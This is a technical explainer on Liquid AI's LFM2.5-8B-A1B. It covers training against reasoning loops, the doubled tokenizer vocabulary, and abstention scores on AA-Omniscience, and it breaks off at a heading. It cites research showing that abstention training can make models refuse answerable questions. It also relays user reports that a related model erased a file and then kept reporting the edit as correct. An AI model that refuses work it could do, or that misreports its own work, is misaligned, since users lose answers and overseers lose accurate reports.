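where y[c] and y[r] are the two logits, m is the lead that c should have over r, and softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ). The weight w falls from 1 to 0 as the lead grows from zero to m. The preference loss is the sum of these terms divided by the sum of the weights.

With m set to 2, suppose "Wait" has a logit of 5 and "Therefore" has 4. The lead of "Therefore" is −1, the weight is 1, and the term is about 3.05, so training raises the logit of "Therefore" and lowers that of "Wait". Once "Therefore" reaches 5.5 and "Wait" falls to 3.5, the lead is 2, so the weight is zero and the term stops pushing the logits apart.

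Two further terms in the loss limit side effects. The first lets the logits of the rejected and acceptable tokens move freely within a set range, beyond which the penalty grows with the square of the excess. The second penalizes any change from the original logit for every other token in the vocabulary. Paech and colleagues measure these changes in logits rather than probabilities because probabilities must add up to 100%. If "Wait" falls from 60% to 10%, other tokens must gain 50 percentage points between them, and a penalty on changed probabilities would disturb tokens that have nothing to do with the loop.

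Ordinary DPO, by contrast, usually compares two whole answers. An answer that loops for thousands of tokens may have gone wrong at a single token, but DPO lowers the probability of the whole answer. Developers can also apply DPO to single tokens, but it then raises the probability of only one alternative per example, which may become the next overused token. FTPO spreads the probability over several alternatives. DPO also has just one main setting, β, to keep the model close to its original state. Paech and colleagues found that high values hinder learning and low ones let the model drift.

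FTPO's inventors compared it with DPO on Google's Gemma 3 12B, using the same training pairs to reduce unwanted phrases in fiction. FTPO removed 83 to 92% of the phrases and kept writing quality within 1% of the original. DPO removed 80 to 82% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points. Liquid AI's post, whose main author is Paech, includes no such comparison for loops.

Antidoom needs little training. Liquid AI trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, for one pass through the data, and stops as soon as the acceptable tokens beat the rejected one, which is the loop's first token, in only 35% of the examples. This typically cut loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2%, while longer training tended to make the model worse and often created new loops. For the LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint, collecting 20,000 examples took about an hour on eight AMD MI325 chips, and the training took one to two hours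 on one chip.

### How well the remedies work

On the early LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint, the share of answers with loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% on hard mathematics and coding prompts. On Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, it fell from 22.9% to 1% when the model always chose the most likely token. The second result is more reassuring because another company built that model and trained it differently. One round of the procedure can expose other tokens that start loops elsewhere, so Liquid AI suggests repeating it on those tokens.

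Both models also scored higher on benchmarks. Liquid AI attributes this entirely to less looping, because the training examples contain no new mathematics or code. The effect of temperature fits that explanation. Before this training, the LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint looped less and scored better as the temperature rose. Afterwards, it did best at low temperatures and got worse at 1.0. The common advice to run reasoning models at higher temperatures may therefore exist largely because higher temperatures reduce looping.

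LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking had reached an even lower loop rate with an earlier method. For the preference stage, Liquid AI generated six answers to each prompt, including one at temperature zero to provoke loops, and treated any looping answer as the rejected one regardless of the judge's score. Early in RL, it also penalised repeated word sequences. The loop rate was 15.74% after mid-training, 14.98% after supervised fine-tuning, 4.32% after preference training and 0.36% after RL. Fine-tuning on examples without loops evidently did little, and the improvement came from training the model on its own failures.

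The 0.36% figure doesn't show that the earlier method is better than Antidoom, since the models and prompts were different. Research groups also define loops differently. *Right On Q* (2026), a paper on compressed reasoning models, counts a loop only after about eight repetitions or 1,000 characters, so its definition would exclude some answers that Antidoom's search flags. Neither definition covers a model that keeps redoing the same step in new words, which wastes just as much of the user's time.

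### Does LFM2.5-8B-A1B loop?

Liquid AI has not published a loop rate for the finished 8B model, and no outside group appears to have measured one. The May 2026 release post describes a preference stage that finds tokens likely to trigger loops and shifts probability to plausible alternatives. This sounds like Antidoom. Liquid AI promised a separate article on the method, but the July article gives results only for the two models above.

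The 8B model also received a small penalty during RL for overusing restart words such as "Wait". This penalty alone would probably not prevent many loops, because "Wait" and "Alternatively" together started fewer than 6% of the loops in the LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint. But a model that restarts less often may also avoid loops that begin with other words.

The only published figures on looping in the 8B model come from unfinished versions. Smith and colleagues automatically checked its outputs for repeated word sequences while they adapted the model to its new vocabulary. Before the change, 93% of outputs passed, and 88% passed after the last stage of the adaptation. In two failed experiments, the pass rate dropped to 49% and 19%, while scores on some multiple-choice tests held steady or rose. Such tests can miss looping completely because the model only ranks the given options and never writes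 a long text. The 88% figure should not be used as an estimate for the released model, which went through mid-training and all of its post-training afterwards.

In a mildly encouraging outside test, *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) found loops in 2 of 395 long answers by LFM2.5-VL-450M, a much smaller model in the same family that also processes images.

Liquid AI's recommended settings suggest that it still takes precautions against repetitive loops. The example in its documentation for the 8B model uses a temperature of 0.2, which makes loops more likely, and a repetition penalty of 1.05, which counteracts them.

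None of the discussion titles on Liquid AI's Hugging Face page in the first days after the release mentions loops, but one user reported that the full-precision model randomly stopped writing in the middle of its reasoning. Another had the same problem with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. Someone replied that the software running the model might be at fault and asked for prompts that reproduce the problem.

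## How was its vocabulary doubled, and who gains?

Liquid AI extended the old tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, then trained the model to use the new entries. Users who write in Thai, Bengali, Vietnamese or Hindi gain the most, because the old tokenizer needed two to four times as many tokens for the same text in these languages. English users lose a little speed.

### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

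The model's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and builds longer tokens by merging pairs that often occur side by side. Suppose the training text is just "the then this". The pair "t" and "h" occurs three times, more than any other pair, so the first rule merges them into "th". "th" and "e" then occur together twice, so the second rule creates "the". Each rule adds a token, and the process stops when the vocabulary is full. To split a new word, the tokenizer applies the rules in the order it learned them, so "them" becomes "the" and "m".

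Text that was common in training therefore gets long tokens, and rare text stays in small pieces. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report*, Liquid AI built the old vocabulary of 65,536 tokens mainly for English, six other languages and code. Thai and Hindi received few tokens, and they also start at a disadvantage because each of their characters takes three bytes, while an English letter takes one. In Liquid AI's measurements, an old token held on average 4.06 characters of English, but only 0.96 of Hindi and 0.67 of Thai, so the model needed about three steps to write two Thai characters.

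Small models keep small vocabularies because a large one slows down every token they write. To score the next token, the chip has to fetch the whole token table from memory. The table is a tiny part of a large cloud model, but it can be most of a very small one. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, it takes up 170 million of the 270 million parameters (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025, *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*). In LFM2.5-8B-A1B, the table is only 3% of the stored parameters but about 16% of the active ones, up from 9% with the old vocabulary.

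### Adding tokens without starting over

Liquid AI had already trained the model on 35 trillion tokens with the old vocabulary, and starting again with a new tokenizer would have wasted that training. A common shortcut is to train a separate tokenizer on the new languages and add its tokens to the old list. Purason and colleagues show why this wastes space in the vocabulary. If the old rules split "information" into "inform" and "ation", adding the tokens "infor" and "mation" does nothing, because the old rules run first and use up the pieces needed to form them. In tests with four tokenizers and 70 languages, on average 3.6 to 10.5% of the tokens added this way could never be produced.

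Smith and colleagues instead froze the old merge rules and continued BPE on multilingual text. In the example above, a text full of "them" would lead to a third rule that merges "the" and "m". Purason and colleagues developed the same method independently. The method produced no unreachable tokens, and its tokenizers were up to 9.6% more efficient on average than those made with the shortcut.

Of the 64,400 old entries in use, 63,151 carried over as single tokens, and the rest were reserved or special slots. Continued merging added 61,866 new tokens, for a total of 125,017. The remaining places in the 128,000-entry table are spare.

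Software refers to tokens by number, and Liquid AI has given conflicting accounts of whether those numbers changed. It wrote in the release post that most existing tokens kept their numbers, but Smith and colleagues later reported that the new vocabulary reassigns the numbers. Developers who have stored text as token numbers from the old model should convert it again.

### Giving the new tokens a starting point

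Each new token also needs a row in the token table. Smith and colleagues copied the rows of the carried-over tokens unchanged. Because every new token is an exact sequence of old ones, they could set its row to the mean of its parts:

E_new[t] = (1/N) × (E_old[t₁] + E_old[t₂] + … + E_old[t_N])

Here t₁ to t_N are the N old tokens that make up the new token t. Suppose each row had three numbers instead of 2,048, and "the" had the row (2, 0, 4) and "m" had (4, 6, −2). The new token "them" would then start with their average, (3, 3, 1). A sum would give (6, 6, 2), and the rows of long tokens would become far too large, since the longest new token replaces 64 old ones.

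The mean is a crude starting point because it ignores order. Two new tokens with the same parts in a different order start with identical rows, which only training can separate. The model also uses this table to score its output, so a bad row affects both how the model processes a token as input and how likely it is to generate that token.

Training had two stages because changing all the parameters at once damaged abilities the model already had. The first stage changed only the new rows, which contain about 127 million parameters, or 1.5% of the model. It used 600 billion tokens, weighted toward the languages that the old tokenizer split badly. The second stage trained every parameter on another 400 billion tokens from a balanced mixture of languages. Smith and colleagues did not look for the smallest amount of training that would work, so another developer might need less.

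### What happened to quality

Smith and colleagues tested the model on eight benchmarks before the change, right after the swap and after each stage. All scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After swap | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 30.7 | 28.1 | 30.6 | 35.2 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 67.7 | 65.1 | 67.1 | 67.0 |
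| GSM-Plus | Altered GSM8K problems | 46.2 | 44.7 | 46.5 | 42.7 |
| MATH500 | Harder mathematics | 49.2 | 39.0 | 49.4 | 61.8 |
| HumanEval+ | Code | 51.8 | 34.2 | 43.9 | 60.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Code | 10.0 | 7.3 | 11.8 | 14.1 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge, several languages | 39.3 | 37.1 | 39.5 | 43.8 |
| MGSM | School mathematics, several languages | 62.5 | 55.4 | 60.5 | 61.2 |
| **Average** | | **44.7** | **38.9** | **43.7** | **48.3** |

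The swap lowered performance by 5.8 points, and training the new rows recovered 4.8 of them. After the second stage, the model scored 3.6 points higher than before the swap. Smith and colleagues caution that this gain may come from the extra 400 billion tokens of training rather than the new vocabulary. Testing this would require training the old version on the same extra text, and they report no such run. About three-quarters of the net gain comes from MATH500 and HumanEval+, while three of the eight scores fell slightly.

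The two multilingual tests mostly cover languages with plenty of training text, so the average gives little information about the languages the new tokens were for. Smith and colleagues tested those languages with Global-MMLU, which has about 14,000 four-choice questions in each language. Random guessing scores 25%.

| Language | Before | After swap | After stage 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
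| Vietnamese | 35.8 | 25.6 | 47.4 | +11.6 |
| Indonesian | 41.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 | +9.1 |
| Hindi | 32.0 | 26.2 | 39.6 | +7.6 |
| Malay | 38.6 | 32.8 | 45.4 | +6.8 |
| Bengali | 27.4 | 25.0 | 32.2 | +4.8 |
| Arabic | 51.4 | 32.9 | 53.2 | +1.8 |
| English | 62.3 | 59.8 | 64.1 | +1.8 |
| Spanish | 57.5 | 53.8 | 57.2 | −0.3 |

These gains are real, but they start from a low base. If the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know an answer, its Hindi score of 39.6% means that it knew about 19% of the answers, compared with 52% in English. Global-MMLU does not include Thai, the language with the largest saving in tokens, and Smith and colleagues did not test it separately, so Thai has no accuracy score.

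The larger gains probably come more from the additional text in these languages than from the shorter encoding. The new vocabulary saves far more tokens in Bengali than in Indonesian, but accuracy in Bengali rose only about half as much. Most of the improvement in both came in the second stage, when the whole model could learn from the new mixture. Smith and colleagues also attribute the gains to the data in that stage.

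### Two variants that failed

The two failed experiments that made the model loop more were variants of this recipe. In one, Smith and colleagues trained all the rows of the token table in the first stage, including the copied ones, hoping that the copied rows would adjust to the new ones. The model scored 1.8% on HumanEval+ rather than 43.9%, and 27.6% on MATH500 rather than 49.4%. The most likely explanation, which they did not test, is that the copied rows already matched the frozen layers. When training changed those rows, the layers still produced vectors suited to their old values, so the scores for the next token were wrong.

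The other failed version used a mostly English mixture in the second stage. The team had assumed that the first stage had covered the other languages and that English text would protect general ability. MATH500 ended at 27.0% instead of 61.8%, and MGSM at 28.4% instead of 61.2%. On MGSM, French dropped to 10.4% from 71.6% with the balanced mixture, while Japanese lost only 7 points. Smith and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model slips into English more easily in languages that share the English alphabet. That can't explain the drop on MATH500, which is in English. Looping affected about half of this version's outputs and probably caused some of the losses.

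Apart from MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice tests showed almost none of this. The broken model, trained on the mostly English mixture, scored 64.9% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge in English, against 64.7% for the model trained on the balanced mixture. It did better on MMMLU, with 48.3% against 43.8%. On these tests the model only has to rank the letters A, B, C and D, whereas a mathematics solution of 200 tokens needs 200 acceptable choices in a row. If the model goes wrong at 1% of tokens, only 13% of such solutions contain no errors. On MMLU-Pro, which is also multiple choice, the broken model scored 20.6% against 35.2%.

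This finding weakens the evidence for the language gains, because Global-MMLU works the same way. A higher score shows that the model picks the right answer more often in Vietnamese or Hindi, but not that it writes either language well. Smith and colleagues report no writing test in Hindi, Vietnamese or Thai.

The two kinds of test gave very different results for Spanish. Its Global-MMLU score fell by 0.3 points, which is within the noise, but its MGSM score fell from 69.6% to 56.4% with the balanced mixture used for the released model. MGSM has only 250 problems per language, so a change of a few points means little, but a 13-point drop is hard to dismiss as noise. French and German scores each rose by about 6 points on the same test. All of these scores come from before mid-training and post-training, which may have repaired the loss in Spanish.

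### How much faster is it?

A larger vocabulary makes each token slower to write, but a token may now hold more text. Smith and colleagues therefore compare characters per second:

new speed ÷ old speed = (new characters per token ÷ old characters per token) × (new tokens per second ÷ old tokens per second)

The first factor is the compression, which varies by language but is the same on every device. The second is how much the larger token table slows the model, which depends mainly on the device. The team took the weights of LFM2-8B-A1B, changed only the size of the table and had both versions process the same tokens. Text generation slowed by 7.4% on the graphics processor of an Apple M4 Max, by 8.6% on its CPU and by 9.4% on a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 chip. The larger table adds 8% to the parameters used per token, so slowdowns of about this size are expected.

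For Thai on the phone, the speedup is 4.00 × 0.906 = 3.62. For English it is 1.01 × 0.906 = 0.91, so the same text takes longer to appear. Text on the phone appears as fast as before if the new tokenizer fits about 10% more of it into each token.

| Language | Compression, paper | Compression, release post | Speed per character on the phone, paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 4.00× | 3.38× | 3.62× |
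| Bengali | 3.35× | not given | 3.03× |
| Vietnamese | 2.59× | 2.18× | 2.35× |
| Hindi | 2.38× | 2.20× | 2.16× |
| Arabic | 1.40× | 1.39× | 1.27× |
| Korean | 1.19× | 1.18× | 1.08× |
| Chinese | 1.09× | 1.10× | 0.99× |
| Japanese | 1.08× | 1.07× | 0.98× |
| French | 1.05× | 1.04× | 0.95× |
| Spanish | 1.04× | 1.04× | 0.94× |
| German | 1.03× | 1.04× | 0.93× |
| English | 1.01× | 1.02× | 0.91× |

The release post reports a 238% improvement for Thai, which means 3.38 times as many characters per token (2.269 instead of 0.671). This is smaller than the paper's factor of 4.0. The two sets of figures agree closely for most languages and differ mainly for Thai, Vietnamese, Hindi and Indonesian.

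The difference most likely comes from the test texts, since the same two tokenizers would give the same overall ratio on the same text. Smith and colleagues used FineWeb 2, a collection of web pages, for every language except English, while Liquid AI did not name the text behind the release post's table. Thai pages with many numbers and English names, for example, would shrink less than pure Thai prose. With the release post's ratios, the speedup on the phone would be about 3.1 for Thai and 2.0 for both Hindi and Vietnamese, so the exact gain depends on what people write.

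Another reason the speedups are estimates is that nobody timed the old and new models writing Thai. Smith and colleagues decided against that test because the two released models differ in much more than their vocabulary, and only the new one writes a reasoning trace. Instead, they multiplied two measurements and assumed that the larger table slows each step by the same percentage for every language and length of text. This is a reasonable approximation for short texts. In a long conversation, the chip also has to read the growing attention cache at each step, so the percentage slowdown from the larger table shrinks.

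The reasoning trace is a bigger problem for users. Suppose the model reasons in English for 1,500 tokens and then writes a Thai answer of 300 characters. The phone speeds in the paper are 53 tokens per second with the old table and 48 with the new one. At those speeds, and with the release post's figures for Thai, the new table would cut the time for the answer from 8.4 seconds to 2.8, but the trace would go from 28 seconds to 31. The total wait would fall from about 37 seconds to 34, or only 8%. If the model reasoned in Thai, the whole response would speed up as much as the answer does.

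Prompts avoid this drawback because the larger table did not measurably slow down reading. The time to read a Thai document should therefore fall roughly in proportion to its token count. The document also takes up less of the context window. At the release post's rates, 128,000 tokens hold about 290,000 characters of Thai with the new tokenizer and would have held 86,000 with the old one.

### Why stop at 128,000?

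Smith and colleagues also timed tables with about 192,000 and 256,000 entries. On the Snapdragon phone, writing was 26% slower than with the original table at 192,000 and 37% slower at 256,000. At the larger size, a language would need 1.59 times as much text per token as with the old tokenizer to break even. Only Thai, Bengali, Vietnamese and Hindi pass that mark, and they already do so with a smaller table. The team also expected a second doubling to save fewer tokens than the first. Liquid AI's *Tokenizer Expansion*, a July 2026 post that summarises the paper, gives the same reason for stopping at one doubling.

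The paper's own data make this less clear for Hindi and Bengali. Going from 128,000 to 256,000 entries would cut the phone's speed by another 30%, so a language would need at least 30% fewer tokens to make up for it. Smith and colleagues compared their tokenizer with that of Google's Gemma 3, which has 262,000 entries. On the same text, Gemma's used 49% fewer tokens for Hindi and 57% fewer for Bengali, but only 20% fewer for Thai and 2% fewer for Vietnamese. A larger vocabulary with Gemma's coverage would have made Hindi and Bengali even faster, but English, German and most other languages much slower. Stopping at 128,000 is a sensible compromise for a model that has to serve all of them.

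The smaller vocabulary did well elsewhere in that comparison. Liquid AI's new tokenizer needed 11.3 million tokens for the whole mixed collection of text, fewer than the tokenizers of GPT-4o (12.0 million), Gemma 3 (12.7 million), Mistral Small 3.1 (13.9 million) and Qwen3 (14.8 million). The ranking depends on the mix of languages and code, which Liquid AI chose. For a model built to call tools, the more useful result is for JSON, a format that software commonly uses to exchange data. The new tokenizer needs 11% fewer tokens for JSON than the old one, enough to offset the slower writing on the phone.

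### The languages Liquid AI supports

Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese, the languages that gain most, are not on the model's list of supported languages. At release, Liquid AI's model card named nine: English, Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. Liquid AI later added Italian. When a user asked why, the company said it had been unsure of the model's Italian but was confident enough after a manual review.

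Of the supported languages, the model writes only Arabic and Korean clearly faster on the phone. Chinese and Japanese stay at about the same speed, and so does Portuguese if one applies the phone's slowdown to the release post's figures. A developer who wants to offer a Thai or Hindi assistant gets a much faster model, but the company doesn't promise that it writes either language well, so the developer should have native speakers check its answers first.

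The August 2026 release post for Liquid AI's next model, the smaller, dense LFM2.5-2.6B, describes the same method of doubling the vocabulary. The model card lists 16 supported languages, including Hindi, Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian.

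## Does it invent fewer facts, or only answer fewer questions?

LFM2.5-8B-A1B gives far fewer wrong answers than its predecessor, almost entirely because it now often declines to answer. The number of questions it gets right has barely changed. When it does answer the hard questions in the AA-Omniscience test, it is still wrong about four times in five.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Most knowledge tests count only right answers, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, designed AA-Omniscience to penalize wrong guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that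 were ambiguous or too easy. All the questions are in English and have a short, exact answer. For example, a model must name the 2020 Privy Council case that dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law.

The model gets no tools, and its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right figure is 24.8, for instance, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The main score is

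index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions.

It runs from −100 to 100, and declining a question costs nothing. The hallucination rate looks only at the questions the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

### What changed, per 1,000 questions

Liquid AI reports that LFM2.5-8B-A1B answered 8.67% of the questions correctly and had a non-hallucination rate of 63.47%. Out of 1,000 questions, that means it got about 87 right. It gave wrong answers to 36.53% of the other 913, or 334, and declined the remaining 580. The table below shows the same calculation for other models in Liquid AI's comparison. "Declined" includes partially correct answers, and rounding in the published figures causes small mismatches with the index.

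| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Index | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 73 | 858 | 69 | −78.4 | 8% |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 87 | 334 | 580 | −24.7 | 21% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 81 | 588 | 331 | −50.7 | 12% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 144 | 764 | 92 | −62.1 | 16% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 146 | 645 | 209 | −49.2 | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 172 | 687 | 141 | −51.5 | 20% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 188 | 699 | 113 | −51.3 | 21% |

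Compared with its predecessor, the new model gave 524 fewer wrong answers, declined 511 more questions and got 13 more right. The drop in wrong answers accounts for about 52 of the 54 points it gained on the index.

The 13 extra right answers may be noise. Artificial Analysis has published only 600 of the questions, and the release post doesn't say which set Liquid AI used. But every accuracy figure in its comparison matches a whole number of answers out of 3,000, which would fit five runs on the public 600. In that case, the rise from 7.33% to 8.67% amounts to eight questions. The gain on the index is much too large to be noise, since the scores of three rivals moved by less than three points when Liquid AI tested them again for its August 2026 post on LFM2.5-2.6B.

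The new model also tends to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong. Its predecessor was right in 8% of the answers it gave. The new model got 87 of its 421 answers right, compared with the roughly 33 expected if it had the same factual knowledge and answered questions at random.

### How a model learns to decline

Liquid AI credits the improvement to an RL stage on a varied set of knowledge questions. The reward was based on "avg@k", the average over k sampled answers to the same question. The stage was meant to reinforce declining to answer where the model's knowledge is unreliable, while preserving what it already knew. The release post doesn't give the formula, the number of samples or the questions, so any explanation of how the reward works has to be inferred from other researchers' published work on similar methods.

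Reasoning alone probably didn't produce the change. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*, a news article about the smaller LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, reports an index of −83 for that model, lower than the −75 for the version that answers directly.

If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a model should always guess. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 1. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns on average

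p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is more than zero only if p is above 50%. Raising the reward for declining to 0.2 moves the threshold to 60%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this setting directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. A moderate reward for declining cut errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models, which is a warning for anyone training a small one.

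*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that fixed rewards of this kind can make a model refuse too often. On a hard question, a model might give seven wrong answers and decline once. The refusal scores above the group's average, so RL reinforces it, even if the model could have found the right answer with more tries. Early in training, groups with only wrong answers and refusals far outnumber the other groups that teach the model when to decline. The model therefore drifts toward refusing everything, and once all its attempts earn the same reward, it stops learning. With the smallest batches, Llama-3.1-8B soon declined every question.

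Sampling several answers to the same question can prevent this, because the share that is right shows how well the model knows that fact. Say the question asks for the year of a treaty and k is eight. If six answers are right, the average is 0.75, and training can reward right answers and penalize refusals. If none is right, training can reward refusals instead. Gao and colleagues used a rule of this type. When at least one sampled answer was right, right answers scored 1, while wrong answers and refusals scored −1. When none was right, refusals scored 1 and wrong answers scored −1. *REIN* (2026) uses the same test for whether a model knows something, and notes that the result depends on the number of answers sampled and the sampling settings.

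An average can set a stricter threshold than "at least one" correct answer. If the model gets only one answer right out of eight, it may have guessed, and its low average of 0.125 would reflect that. Liquid AI wanted the model to decline questions beyond its "reliable knowledge", so the reward probably favours declining in such cases.

### Would saying nothing score even better?

A model that declined every question would score 0 and beat every model in Liquid AI's table. It would also have come fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. They acknowledged this weakness but considered it minor in practice, because even the model that answered least often attempted 42% of the questions, about the same share as LFM2.5-8B-A1B.

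Any model with a negative index can raise its score by declining more questions at random. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking gets more than twice as many questions right as Liquid AI's model. If it withheld a random 53% of its answers, it would get about 89 right and 331 wrong per 1,000 questions and score about −24, the same as Liquid AI's model. The scores would match because 21% of the answers that each model gives are right. Abstention training made the Liquid AI model's answers about as likely to be right as Qwen's, and its lead on the index comes from giving fewer of them.

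Liquid AI's lead also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The index assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If the harm is less than about 0.28 times the benefit of a right answer, the Qwen model scores higher. If it is more than that, Liquid AI's model scores higher, but both models score below zero, so the user would do better to ask neither. For questions this hard, then, relying on LFM2.5-8B-A1B's memory is never the best of the three options. Easier questions could give a different result.

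A model can raise its score on the index by knowing more or by declining to answer more questions, so the score alone can't show that one model knows more than another. Liquid AI's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026) nonetheless uses that model's score of −29.5 to say that it "leads on knowledge" among its rivals. LFM2.5-2.6B has less than a third as many parameters as the 8B model, and its training included a specialist teacher for knowledge and "hallucination control".

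The hallucination rate depends even less on knowledge, since a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has 11%. LFM2.5-8B-A1B has about 37% on the older version. The highest accuracy on v1.1 is 68%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

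### If the model can look things up

Liquid AI built the model to use tools. When an assistant has a search tool, recognizing that it doesn't know something can lead it to search instead of giving a wrong answer, a benefit the index doesn't measure. Jackson and colleagues make this argument for models that know little but rarely guess, citing Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%.

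Liquid AI's figures show how large the benefit could be. If each model searched whenever it would otherwise decline, and always found the right answer, LFM2.5-8B-A1B would get about two-thirds of the questions right, compared with 30% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and 14% for LFM2-8B-A1B. These are upper limits, because searches fail and models misread results. They also assume that a model searches in exactly the cases where it would decline without tools, which AA-Omniscience doesn't test.

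Even in this ideal case, the model would still give 334 wrong answers per 1,000 without searching. A developer can avoid most of those by making the assistant search before every factual answer, though this takes some time. The ability to decline and the advantage over Qwen would then matter much less.

Knowledge also helps a model search. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that launched the test, gives the example of a question about MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that has never heard of the Model Context Protocol may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. LFM2.5-8B-A1B knows less than most of its rivals, so it is more prone to this kind of mistake.

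### Does it refuse too much?

The danger in abstention training is that a model also stops giving answers it knows. Liquid AI has not published scores from just before and after that stage, so the cost for LFM2.5-8B-A1B is unknown. Gao and colleagues measured it on Llama-3.1-8B, using questions that people had typed into Google (all figures in percent):

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
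| None, only asked to decline if unsure | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| Rewards based on sampled answers | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |

Compared with the untrained model, the method based on sampled answers raised accuracy by 4 points and cut wrong answers by more than two-thirds. But training for accuracy alone reached 56.3% accuracy, so teaching the model to decline evidently gave up much of the accuracy it could have gained.

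The same may be true of LFM2.5-8B-A1B. Liquid AI pre-trained it on more than three times as much text as its predecessor, and it reasons before answering, yet its accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. This may be because it now declines some questions it could answer, or because a model of its size has little room for more facts, which is Liquid AI's explanation for hallucinations in small models generally. Forcing the model to guess on every question would help distinguish between these explanations.

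Gao and colleagues also tested whether refusals spread to other tasks. With fixed rewards, Llama-3.1-8B declined 57% of a set of biomedical questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 55.8% to 39%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, it declined 28% and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%, although the training had included no puzzles. With the method based on sampled answers, accuracy instead rose to 57.7% on the biomedical questions and fell only to 62.5% on the puzzles. Neither method caused many refusals on school mathematics.

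There is no comparable test of LFM2.5-8B-A1B. Its scores in mathematics and tool use rose well above its predecessor's, so widespread refusal there is unlikely. A more realistic worry is that it declines less often in ordinary use than on AA-Omniscience, whose prompt explicitly invites it to. In *This Model Has Virtually No Broad Knowledge*, posted on the model's Hugging Face page, phil111 complained that the model got the main characters of hugely popular shows wrong and invented everything it said about the Canadian sitcom *Corner Gas*. This is one user's report, without the prompts or outputs, but it concerns the sort of question the model should have declined.

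A model that declines to answer from memory may still fail to detect bad data from a tool. One user of LFM2.5-2.6B reported that it received data in the wrong format and presented the result as fact, while Gemma-4-E4B handled a similar task correctly. Another said that the model erased the rest of a file while editing it, then repeatedly reported that the edit was correct. Both reports are anecdotes about the smaller model, but developers should test the 8B model for the same failure because AA-Omniscience doesn't include tool results.

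## Does it match models of 20 billion parameters or more?

LFM2.5-8B-A1B roughly matches three models of 20 billion parameters or more at following instructions in Liquid AI's own tests, although one of those comparisons looks unreliable. It is well behind them in competition mathematics, and it is also behind in science, according to independent scores.

### What Liquid AI claimed

The phrase "on par" comes from press reports, while Liquid AI wrote "competitive". Liquid AI made its strongest claim in the release post about instruction following, describing the model as "matching bigger MoEs like Gemma 4-26B". In the model card, it also mentioned "much larger dense" models, but the largest dense model in the release post's tables has 8 billion parameters.

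Three models in those tables have more than 20 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, from July 2025, activates 3.3 billion parameters per token. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, which activates 3.6 billion, on 5 August 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-20b (High)*. Google released Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which activates 3.8 billion, on 2 April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 26B A4B*. The first two were about ten months old when Liquid AI published its comparison.

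Stronger models of that size already existed. Six weeks before the release, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) ranked such models by the company's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and agentic work. Among MoEs with 3 to 4 billion active parameters, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B led with 37 points, ahead of Gemma-4-26B-A4B (31), GLM-4.7-Flash (30), Nemotron Cascade 2 (28) and gpt-oss-20b (about 24). Two dense models scored higher, Qwen3.5-27B (42) and Gemma 4 31B (39). A day later Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Intelligibberish, 2026). Liquid AI compared its model with only two of these, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and gpt-oss-20b.

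"Models of 20 billion parameters or more" is a very loose standard. On that index, gpt-oss-20b scored 18 points below Qwen3.5-27B, so a model could match gpt-oss-20b and still be far behind Qwen3.5-27B.

### The scores

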